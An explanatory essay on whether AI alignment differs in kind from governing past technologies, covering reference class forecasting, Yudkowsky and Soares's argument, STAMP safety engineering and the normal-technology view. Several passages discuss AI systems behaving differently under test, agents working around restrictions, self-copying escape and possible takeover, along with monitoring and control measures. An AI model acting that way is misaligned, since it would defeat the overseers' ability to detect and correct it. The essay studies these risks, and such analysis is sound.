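# Is AI alignment a different kind of problem from governing other technologies, and should past technologies inform estimates of AI risk?

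## Two questions and the terms needed to answer them

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when no one is checking. Employers face a similar problem with sales staff on commission, who may push products that customers do not need when the manager is away. Technology governance, which is older and broader, consists of the laws, standards, liability rules, inspections and institutions that societies use to manage a technology's harms. For cars, it includes driving licences, crash tests, speed limits and the courts that decide who pays after a collision.

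Some researchers fear that a failure of alignment could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Disagreements about how likely that is often begin with a disagreement about how to estimate it. Some people start from how earlier technologies turned out, and others from arguments about how advanced AI would work.

People in this dispute tend to treat two questions as one. The question of kind is whether alignment differs in kind from the problems societies met when they governed earlier technologies. The question of evidence is whether the record of those technologies should change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. The answer to one does not settle the other, so there are four possible positions. For example, someone could think alignment is a new kind of problem and still find the history useful, or think it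 is an ordinary problem and find the history uninformative.

| | The record of past technologies is good evidence | The record of past technologies is poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is a new kind of problem** | The workings are new, but the outcomes still follow rates seen elsewhere | Nothing comparable has happened, so only arguments about how AI works can help |
| **Alignment is an ordinary problem of governance** | Past technologies show how to manage AI and also how often things go wrong | Familiar tools apply, but no past case is close enough to the feared outcome to give a rate |

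The top right cell holds the superintelligence view, that AI will soon far exceed human ability, so past technologies are a poor guide. Most people would expect to find its opponents in the bottom left. The other two cells need more explanation.

Even a new technology can have past cases that help predict how it will fare. An article in McKinsey Quarterly gives an example from outside AI. In the 1970s, the music company EMI entered the medical market with the computed tomography (CT) scanner, a breakthrough developed by its researcher Godfrey Hounsfield, who later won a Nobel Prize. EMI had little experience of medical sales, but plenty of other companies had moved into unfamiliar businesses before. Its managers relied on the merits of the invention and overlooked those cases, and the venture went badly.

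The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also belong in the bottom right cell. They hold the normal-technology view, that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which people can keep under control. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to calculate its odds from the history of such technologies. They still accept qualitative lessons from earlier breakthroughs and disasters. Showing that AI is ordinary is therefore not enough to establish a rate of catastrophe, and the historical record could still be useful even if AI is new.

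### Predicting from similar cases and predicting from causes

Suppose someone wants to guess whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, an example from *Superforecasting*, by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that Econlib's *outside first* (2015) repeats. A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the outcomes of similar past cases and at first ignores the family's particulars, so the guess starts from the share of American households that own pets, about 62 percent. A forecaster who takes the inside view predicts from a model of the case's own details and causes, such as children who want a dog and a father who is allergic.

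The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups the new case with, here American households. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, here 62 percent. Car insurers may start with a reference class of all the drivers in a customer's city and then, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, narrow it by age or type of car. Each narrowing can change the base rate, and the data don't determine where to stop, which is called the reference class problem.

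An analogy is an inference from one known case to another based on shared features rather than on a frequency. An engineer who knows that one slender bridge deck swayed dangerously in the wind may be right to worry about another, even without knowing what share of such bridges sway. Much of the writing on AI policy argues by analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and concludes that such comparisons can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially. They may well help policymakers design an inspection regime, for example, but they don't provide a probability that the regime will fail.

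People now use "outside view" loosely. *Inside outside view*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, notes that the term's possible meaning has grown beyond prediction from similar cases. Only the narrow meaning is backed by a research record.

### Where the distinction comes from

That research began with *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which separated two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes the outcomes of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information even when they know it.

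Kahneman and Tversky named one result of this habit the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of missed deadlines, and they often do so even when a low estimate works against them. This is partly because a project finishes on time only if many things go right. For a building to open on schedule, the materials must arrive, the workers must not go on strike, the weather must hold, and so must much else. If ten independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so at least one will happen about 65 percent of the time. A planner who considers each mishap separately and finds it unlikely will therefore be far too confident. Kahneman and Tversky recommended what they then called the external approach, which is to set aside the list of mishaps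 and find out how long such projects usually take.

Their remedy kept a place for the expert's own judgment. The expert chooses a reference class, finds its average, makes a personal estimate, and then judges how well estimates of that sort have predicted outcomes before. The last step pulls the estimate toward the average:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

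Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the expert's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, so ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

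Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that a forecaster who follows this formula will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that in most situations this isn't worth doing. Their argument is convincing for a publisher, who can survive missing a best-seller, but weaker where a single miss would be ruinous. Kahneman and Tversky also cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

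Kahneman's best-known illustration is a failure of his own. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked each member to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*). He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose estimate had been similar to the others, to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and nobody ever used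 the textbook.

The story is useful because the expert had known about the other teams all along but had not connected them with his own forecast. Kahneman calls the match between seven to ten years and the actual eight a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method, and the figures came from one man's memory. In general, Kahneman claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may reveal that the inside-view estimates are not even close.

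### Why the outside view works for building projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for public works. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) sets out three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. He calculated from 172 completed road projects that planners who want an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should add 32 percent to their estimate. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004.

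Construction suits this treatment because many roads and railways have been built, and their forecast and actual costs were recorded. The forecasts also tend to be too low. Actual costs exceeded them by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads. Flyvbjerg reasons that if poor data were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as forecasting improved, but they did neither over 70 years of records. He blames optimism and promoters who deliberately underestimate costs to win funding. Correcting forecasts with past outcomes works against both, provided that the people in charge want an accurate figure.

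Later tests mostly support reference class forecasting, with exceptions. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles. A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that the method made cost forecasts more accurate. In Iceland, where the road authority's forecasts were already good, another study found no clear reason to switch. A researcher who followed a large Danish public project over several years found no improvement. Among 57 hydropower projects with World Bank finance, the method would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building. The evidence that optimism causes the overruns is mixed, and some studies found estimators who were too pessimistic.

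### What that success depends on

The good results come from a particular setting, and a forecaster who wants to carry the method elsewhere has to check how much of that setting comes along. These are the main conditions:

1. There are many finished cases. Nuclear power plants are rare enough to make the statistics difficult. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so cost estimators there have to borrow other projects of similar novelty and complexity, as Cantarelli and colleagues report.
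2. Someone has measured the outcome in a unit that carries over from case to case. The costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but Kahneman and Tversky point out that the percentages by which they ran over budget are not. A change of unit can sometimes produce a reference class where there seemed to be none.
3. Similar causes produce the old outcomes and the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses, through car accidents, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20 percent, to political events, where the choice gets much fuzzier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the superintelligence view, grants that the outside view wins on problems from "a barrel of causally similar problems". In the passage that *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes, he adds that it fails when the underlying causes change, because people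 then only argue about which past cases are similar.
4. Those causes stay put. Seventy years of steady overruns make next year's overrun a fair bet. If the technology or the rules change while a project is under way, a class that fitted at the start may no longer fit.
5. The forecasters' own errors run in a known direction, so that the record has something to correct. In Iceland it had little.
6. The outcome in question lies within the range of what has already happened. Flyvbjerg concedes that a method built on precedent may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.
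7. Results come back often enough for forecasters to learn from them. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 percent of the time. Forecasters of the next day's temperature do much better, and Kahneman and Tversky credit the repetition and the feedback.

People are too quick to decide that their own case fails such tests. Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency to consider problems as unique, and *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. The feeling that AI is unlike anything before it is therefore weak evidence until someone can say which features are new and why the outcome would depend on them. Still, some problems do lack comparable past cases. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky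 gave the examples of predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. For questions like these, they wrote, the expert has only the details of the case to go on.

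## What would make alignment a different kind of problem

"AI is different" is too vague a claim for anyone to check. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, not as factual disagreements about the technology. Some of the dispute becomes factual again if a list of properties replaces the single claim:

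1. Developers train the system's behaviour instead of specifying it.
2. The system pursues goals and can work around safeguards.
3. It may behave differently when someone is testing it.
4. A failure may be irreversible, so that there is no second attempt.
5. Events may move faster than institutions.
6. One system has very general uses.
7. AI may help to build its successors.

None of these is wholly new. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss a similar list and note that automated planning, learning from feedback and software copying all have long histories. The more useful questions are how far each precedent applies to AI and what observations would show that AI goes beyond it.

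### Training in place of specification

A programmer who wants a payroll program to round wages to the nearest penny writes a line of code that does so, and can find that line later. The developers of a large AI model instead adjust an enormous number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well, and no line of code makes the model polite or honest. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can nudge a model in a general direction, such as being helpful, but can't specify its goals precisely or make sure that it keeps them in settings unlike its training.

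People have long relied on trials and records to use things they could not explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully understand how they work. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of early metallurgists, who mixed and heated metals and recorded which recipes worked, though they could not predict an alloy's crystal structure.

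This works as long as use resembles testing. A drug usually acts on later patients much as it acted on the patients in the trial, but users of a general-purpose model make requests that its testers never thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives this as a major reason why fields such as insurance and criminal justice still rely mostly on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate all the conditions of its use. A sepsis-detection tool from the company Epic, for example, looked accurate in internal validation but did much worse in hospitals.

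Developers who know a model's training data and methods could test for this property by trying to predict the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If their predictions are usually right, it matters little that nobody specified the behaviour. If their errors persist as models become more capable, medicine becomes a less and less useful precedent.

### Goals, safeguards and tests

Computer security specialists have decades of experience with opponents, and they assume that an attacker will look for whatever the defenders missed. Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to adopt the same "security mindset", as *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* reports. Many defences carry over, including narrow permissions, activity logs and a rule that two people must approve a large payment. However, most attackers start outside the system. If alignment fails, the opponent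 may be the AI itself, which its owners have already given access. A dishonest bank employee is a closer precedent, but a bank can dismiss an employee, while an AI might be harder to remove because it could copy itself.

Whether AI systems pursue goals depends partly on how people set them up. A model can write a plan, but it cannot carry it out unless someone connects it to tools. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the usual arrangement as a loop in which the system takes a step, observes the result and chooses the next step. They also discuss a mathematical result showing that, in some simplified settings, the best strategy is to keep options open or gain power, but they caution that trained systems need not follow such strategies.

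Evidence of this property would be an agent that works around a restriction to reach its goal without being told to. Agents did this in several incidents in 2026. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept doing it after developers had tried to train it not to, and hid what it was doing.

Hidden behaviour can also make tests unreliable. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, so investigators could find it and courts could punish the people responsible. But training might produce a similar pattern in an AI system without anyone intending it, and there may be no safe way to test the system under realistic conditions. Yudkowsky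 compares the problem to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

Developers take the possibility seriously. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's 2026 safety policy covers evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test, and behaviour that changes with monitoring. The policy doesn't establish how often these occur. To measure that, researchers can give a model the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. A consistent difference in behaviour would show that the property holds, and a difference that grew with capability would make it a serious problem.

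### Failures without a second attempt

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't test this on a small scale, so they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and went ahead. People have therefore faced a decision of this sort before, without being able to use trial and error. The physicists could rely on calculation because they had a theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained AI system will behave.

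An escaped pathogen is a precedent for a failure that people can't undo. A strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world and circulated for about three decades. Nobody could take it back, but people survived and could handle viruses more carefully afterwards. A failure that can't be undone rules out another attempt only if it leaves nobody to learn from it.

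The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that methods of attack have always developed faster than methods of defence, and that defenders have caught up after the damage. Catching up afterwards no longer works once a single successful attack could end everything.

Some preconditions of this property are observable, though nobody could observe the property itself and report back. One is that an AI system can copy itself out of its developer's computers and keep running while people try to stop it. Adler and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk, both think this is likely at some point, but they disagree about whether such a system could then cause harm on the scale of extinction. An escape alone would therefore not show whether there is a second attempt.

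### Speed, generality and AI that builds AI

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour, too quickly for regulators to meet and intervene. Regulators responded by extending the automatic halts that stop trading when prices move too far. Institutions can cope with events that move faster than they do if someone has set up safeguards beforehand and knows what should trigger them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will bring many new problems so quickly that there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

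Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as a gap between the capabilities of AI and society's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap between capabilities and control widens whenever capabilities grow faster. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that there is no agreed scale for measuring either, and that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin. A more practical measure compares how long a dangerous capability takes to become widely available after the first sign of it with how long the responsible institutions need to act.

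Electricity and computers are precedents for a technology with many different uses. Nobody could list all the uses of electricity in advance, so governments regulated wiring, appliances and power stations separately. But one trained AI model can run thousands of unrelated services, which may then share its flaws. Finding the same fault in a hospital's software and a bank's, both built on one model, would be evidence of this. Treating AI as a special case also has greater drawbacks because AI has so many uses. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

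Technologies have also long helped to improve themselves. Machinists use lathes to make better lathes, engineers use computers to design chips, and AI now helps to develop AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improved components used in training AI models. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 percent of its own code. Earlier tools never improved beyond human control, because people still chose the problems and judged the results. Recursive self-improvement would require AI to take over that work as well. Sienicki and Sienicki add that experiments, hardware production and budgets could still slow the process. If each generation of AI shortened the time to the next while the human contribution shrank, that would be evidence that the old limits no longer applied. Alignment would then be harder because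 each system would have to pass on the intended goals to the next.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares bring these properties together in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which criticizes the argument, describes the book as the closest thing to a standard version of it.

The book is about what would happen if someone used methods like today's to build superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define as AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. Their *Resources for Chapter 10* defines aligning it as getting useful work from it reliably and without a catastrophe. According to Adler, they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and they expect that people could align it with enough trial and error, as they managed to do with flight. But they claim that trial and error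 will not be available.

They argue that the central difficulty is a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can experiment on it. After the gap, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so methods tested only before the gap must already work. Yudkowsky made the core of this argument earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Friendly behaviour before the gap would not reassure them, because they expect that what makes an AI seem friendly in familiar settings will probably not last once it has new technology and new options (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*).

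They use three fields of engineering to show how hard it is to succeed on a first attempt. Space probes are difficult because nobody can reach them after launch. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed the lander's antenna, so it could receive no further corrections. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to repair mistakes doesn't remove the underlying danger, because the repair mechanism can fail too. Experience and testing help, but may not be enough. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had built up during eleven months in space, under conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

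Nuclear reactors add speed and narrow margins, since a reaction can go from stable to explosive in seconds. Computer security adds an opponent who searches for a case the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that superintelligence would combine the difficulties of all three, and that its builders understand it less well than engineers in those fields understand their systems. For example, nuclear engineers know the rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

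*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the book's online supplement, concedes that some features could make alignment easier than building a reactor. Engineers can't choose the laws of physics, but people who really understood AI could choose a great deal about how it works. The same page lists ten ways in which superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons. Seven concern the technology, its effects or how well people understand it; for example, nuclear weapons don't copy or improve themselves. The other three concern people: private investors don't fund tenfold yearly growth in warheads, physicists agree that the weapons kill, and world leaders work to avoid nuclear war. These three differences come from politics and business in the 2020s. They make the situation more dangerous, but they could change without any advance in alignment, so they can't show that alignment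 is a different kind of problem.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. It grants that the omission would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which everything was lost, but finds no sign of one in experience with AI so far. A commenter replies that gradual progress makes no difference, because engineers would still have to generalise from failures they can observe to failures that would kill them. The commenter's logic is right, but the objection still has some force, because reactors and spacecraft became more reliable as engineers learned from failures. Their record shows how much people can learn while failures are survivable.

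The disagreement is therefore about how much that learning would help once failures stopped being survivable. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, accepts in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* that there will be critical attempts. He thinks of AI development as a series of capability levels, each with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and he thinks work with weaker AI can lower that chance substantially. If the chance at level i is pᵢ, the chance of getting through n levels is

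(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose there are ten levels with a 2 percent risk at each. The chance of getting through them all is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Yudkowsky in effect expects most of the risk to come at one level, and expects lessons from earlier levels to reduce it only a little. Another participant in the discussion points out that his essay doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell how much those lessons would carry over. The optimistic side also has no measurement that extends to superintelligence.

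People could also disagree about which attempt is the critical one. It might be the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, the decision to hand safety research to AI, or the later system that those AIs build. Some plans are meant to avoid a single critical attempt, for instance by detecting misalignment early and switching the system off. Adler answers that the detection scheme would have to work the first time, though he suspects such measures could still add some safety.

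The historical examples can't show that there would be no second attempt at alignment. Yudkowsky's fullest example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929, drawing on the lessons of the First World War. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest in 1940, and France fell. France had no chance to rebuild its defences, but its allies fought on and drew their own lessons. NASA went on to send other probes to Mars. In each case, someone was left to learn from the failure. The claim that nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence rests on arguments about what such a system could and would do. According to Lawfare, the questions that the book leaves open include how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

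### Whether the combination is new

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the difference between AI and earlier technology is "combinatorial", meaning that it lies in AI's combination of features. A unique combination alone proves little, because any technology is unique if described in enough detail. Aeroplanes were the first machines to combine petrol engines, wings and paying passengers, yet ordinary methods made them safe. A rough comparison shows how much some precedents overlap with what people fear from advanced AI.

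| | Not specified by a designer | Works around safeguards | Different under test | No second attempt | Outpaces institutions | Very general | Helps make successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space probe** | No | No | Partly | For that mission | No | No | No |
| **Nuclear reactor** | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Malicious software** | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
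| **Escaped pathogen** | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Computers** | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Ruler with an army** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The closest match is a ruler rather than another technology. Nobody specifies a ruler's character in detail. Ambitious people often behave well until they hold power, and a dictator can remove the checks on his rule and choose an heir. Yudkowsky makes this comparison when he imagines philosophers in a Greek city trying to pick a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. Societies have developed remedies that don't require knowing what a ruler wants, such as elections, term limits and independent courts. But these remedies rely on facts about human beings. Rulers need soldiers who might refuse an order, they grow old and die, and their rivals are about as clever as they are. An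 AI system that could keep itself running without human help and outthink the people overseeing it would not be subject to any of these limits.

A new combination of properties matters most when one property rules out the usual remedy for another. Volkswagen's critics could test its cars on the road, but a realistic test of a powerful AI might be the event that people need to avoid. The physicists of 1945 could use calculation in place of trial and error, but that isn't possible for a system whose workings nobody understands. Software companies fix security holes after an attack reveals them, which works only if they survive the attack. These interactions are the strongest reason to think that alignment could be harder than its parts suggest. They also suggest how it could become a more ordinary problem. For example, better methods for reading a model's internal workings would give researchers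 some of the help that theory gave the physicists.

### What safety engineering assumes about the system it controls

Many safety engineers would object to treating the AI model as the whole problem. They have long dealt with accidents in which every part worked as its makers intended. One of their methods, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A chemical plant, for example, has to keep the pressure in a tank within limits. An accident can happen because a gauge responds too slowly, the operator is wrong about what is in the tank, or managers have rewarded output over caution. STAMP covers the whole structure, from the valve to the organisation and the authorities that oversee it.

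Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied this approach to AI using STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP. In STPA, an analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, diagrams who or what controls what, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could come about. Barrett and colleagues wrote AI-related prompts for the last step and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They examined each part of the control loop: the controller and its picture of the situation, the process under control, the sensors and actuators, and the delays between them.

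System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) improves on older methods of hazard analysis. According to Barrett and colleagues, the older methods worked best when engineers could trace failures to broken parts, and when systems were mostly deterministic, did not learn, and had explicit, stable objectives. AI may not meet any of these conditions. STPA suits AI better because it doesn't require a broken part, so analysts can identify an AI as a source of danger even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it.

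Chin and colleagues go further and place alignment inside a general theory of control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough different responses to handle obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal. The last condition resembles alignment, and it applies to a company's departments as much as to its software. On this account, people lost control of things long before AI existed, and AI well below superhuman ability can cause further losses.

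These methods still work only if the component they control meets certain conditions. Someone must be able to say what counts as unsafe. The sensor data must be free of falsification by the component, or there must be an independent way to catch it. The controller also needs a wide enough range of responses, and enough time, to counter what the component can do. A valve easily meets these conditions. A dishonest employee meets them less well, though audits can partly compensate, and a superintelligence might not meet them at all.

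Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not try to solve alignment or decide whether anyone should build more capable systems. They leave open whether it could apply to superintelligence, for which there can be no evidence yet. They also leave systems with several AI agents and systems that change their own training to later work. STAMP is good evidence that much of AI safety is ordinary engineering and management, but not that the assumptions behind that engineering will continue to hold.

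### Degree, combination and kind

A difference of degree means that AI has more of a property that existing methods already handle, so people can strengthen those methods with longer trials, narrower permissions or faster regulators. A difference of combination means that each property has a remedy that would work if the property occurred alone, but the other properties undermine it. People then have to redesign the whole arrangement from familiar parts. A difference of kind means that an assumption shared by all the existing methods fails, and putting more effort into those methods doesn't restore it.

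*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI emulates it, and that this makes AI a fundamental change even if it arrives slowly. A slow change can be fundamental, but pocket calculators also took over a kind of thinking, and they created no problem of control. Knowing that AI emulates thought isn't enough to tell which safeguard will stop working.

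Alignment would more plausibly be a different kind of problem if overseers could not find out what a system is doing and correct it in time. Drug trials, software security, STAMP and constitutional government all depend on overseers being able to do this in some form. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training without specification and very general uses are differences of degree. Agents that work around restrictions and models that might recognise a test come closer to a difference of combination, because they weaken the testing that would otherwise make up for not understanding the system. A difference of kind would require systems that defeat their overseers' best efforts to detect and correct problems, but so far people have been able to discover problems and change or withdraw the models.

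That record is less reassuring because the early form of a problem doesn't always resemble the late one. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* describes problems that people could solve if they saw them coming, but whose early versions don't force anyone to find a general solution. Fixes that work on the early versions may then fail on the later ones. If alignment is such a problem, it could seem to differ only in degree from the problems of other technologies until very late.

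## The case that AI is an ordinary technology, and how it has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it like other powerful technologies. In their view, people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

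Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and those changed almost everything. Each of the three claims could be right or wrong independently of the others. For example, a hospital could sensibly treat today's AI as a tool even if the prediction proved wrong in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the prediction as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

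### Why a fast technology can have slow effects

The prediction starts from a distinction between four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the sequence with software. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps, and the last stage, diffusion, might be software tailored to each user.

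AI develops at different speeds in different fields. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by learning from practice, but that took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash freely. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers have to learn it again in each sector. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies have good reason to limit.

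Diffusion can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of a similar delay in early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

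Narayanan and Kapoor intend this argument to hold however fast invention becomes. If a better model came out every week, a hospital would still need to test it, train its staff and settle who was liable for mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they therefore told readers not to take a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

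### Why people could stay in control

Slow economic effects would not make AI safe, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They divide the feared path to a loss of control into two steps: greater capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to the loss of control. Proponents of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can reach and do.

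Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible partly because they reject the usual conception of superintelligence. They argue that intelligence has no single scale on which to rank animals, humans and future AI, though popular diagrams show one. The important quantity, in their view, is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another of these tools, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

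Chess is an exception, because fast calculation decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than follow the computer's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like this. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

If they are right, ordinary methods of control have a good chance of working. An AI agent that orders a hospital's supplies could have access only to the ordering system. A spending limit could stop it automatically, staff could cancel its orders, and a simpler program could watch for odd purchases. None of these measures depends on the agent being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

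Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have reasons to use such methods. Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Where markets fail, regulation can help, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. They admit that regulation worked less well for social media, because harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

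The steps of the argument draw on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Support from past technologies | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects take decades | Electricity, computers and the internet | AI needs similar changes in organisations |
| Unsafe systems don't reach important work | Aviation and self-driving cars, though not social media | Faults appear first where less is at stake |
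| AI doesn't far outperform people who use AI | Tools have always added to human power | Few tasks depend on superhuman speed |
| Monitoring and limited access keep AI under control | Cybersecurity and industrial safety | AI doesn't learn to defeat these measures |
| Engineers can manage deception | Little | Better AI helps detection more than deception |

The economic half of the case has good historical support. The safety half, which bears on alignment, relies much more on the assumptions about AI. The history of electricity, for example, includes no machine that searched for ways around its own safety controls. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two halves barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other.

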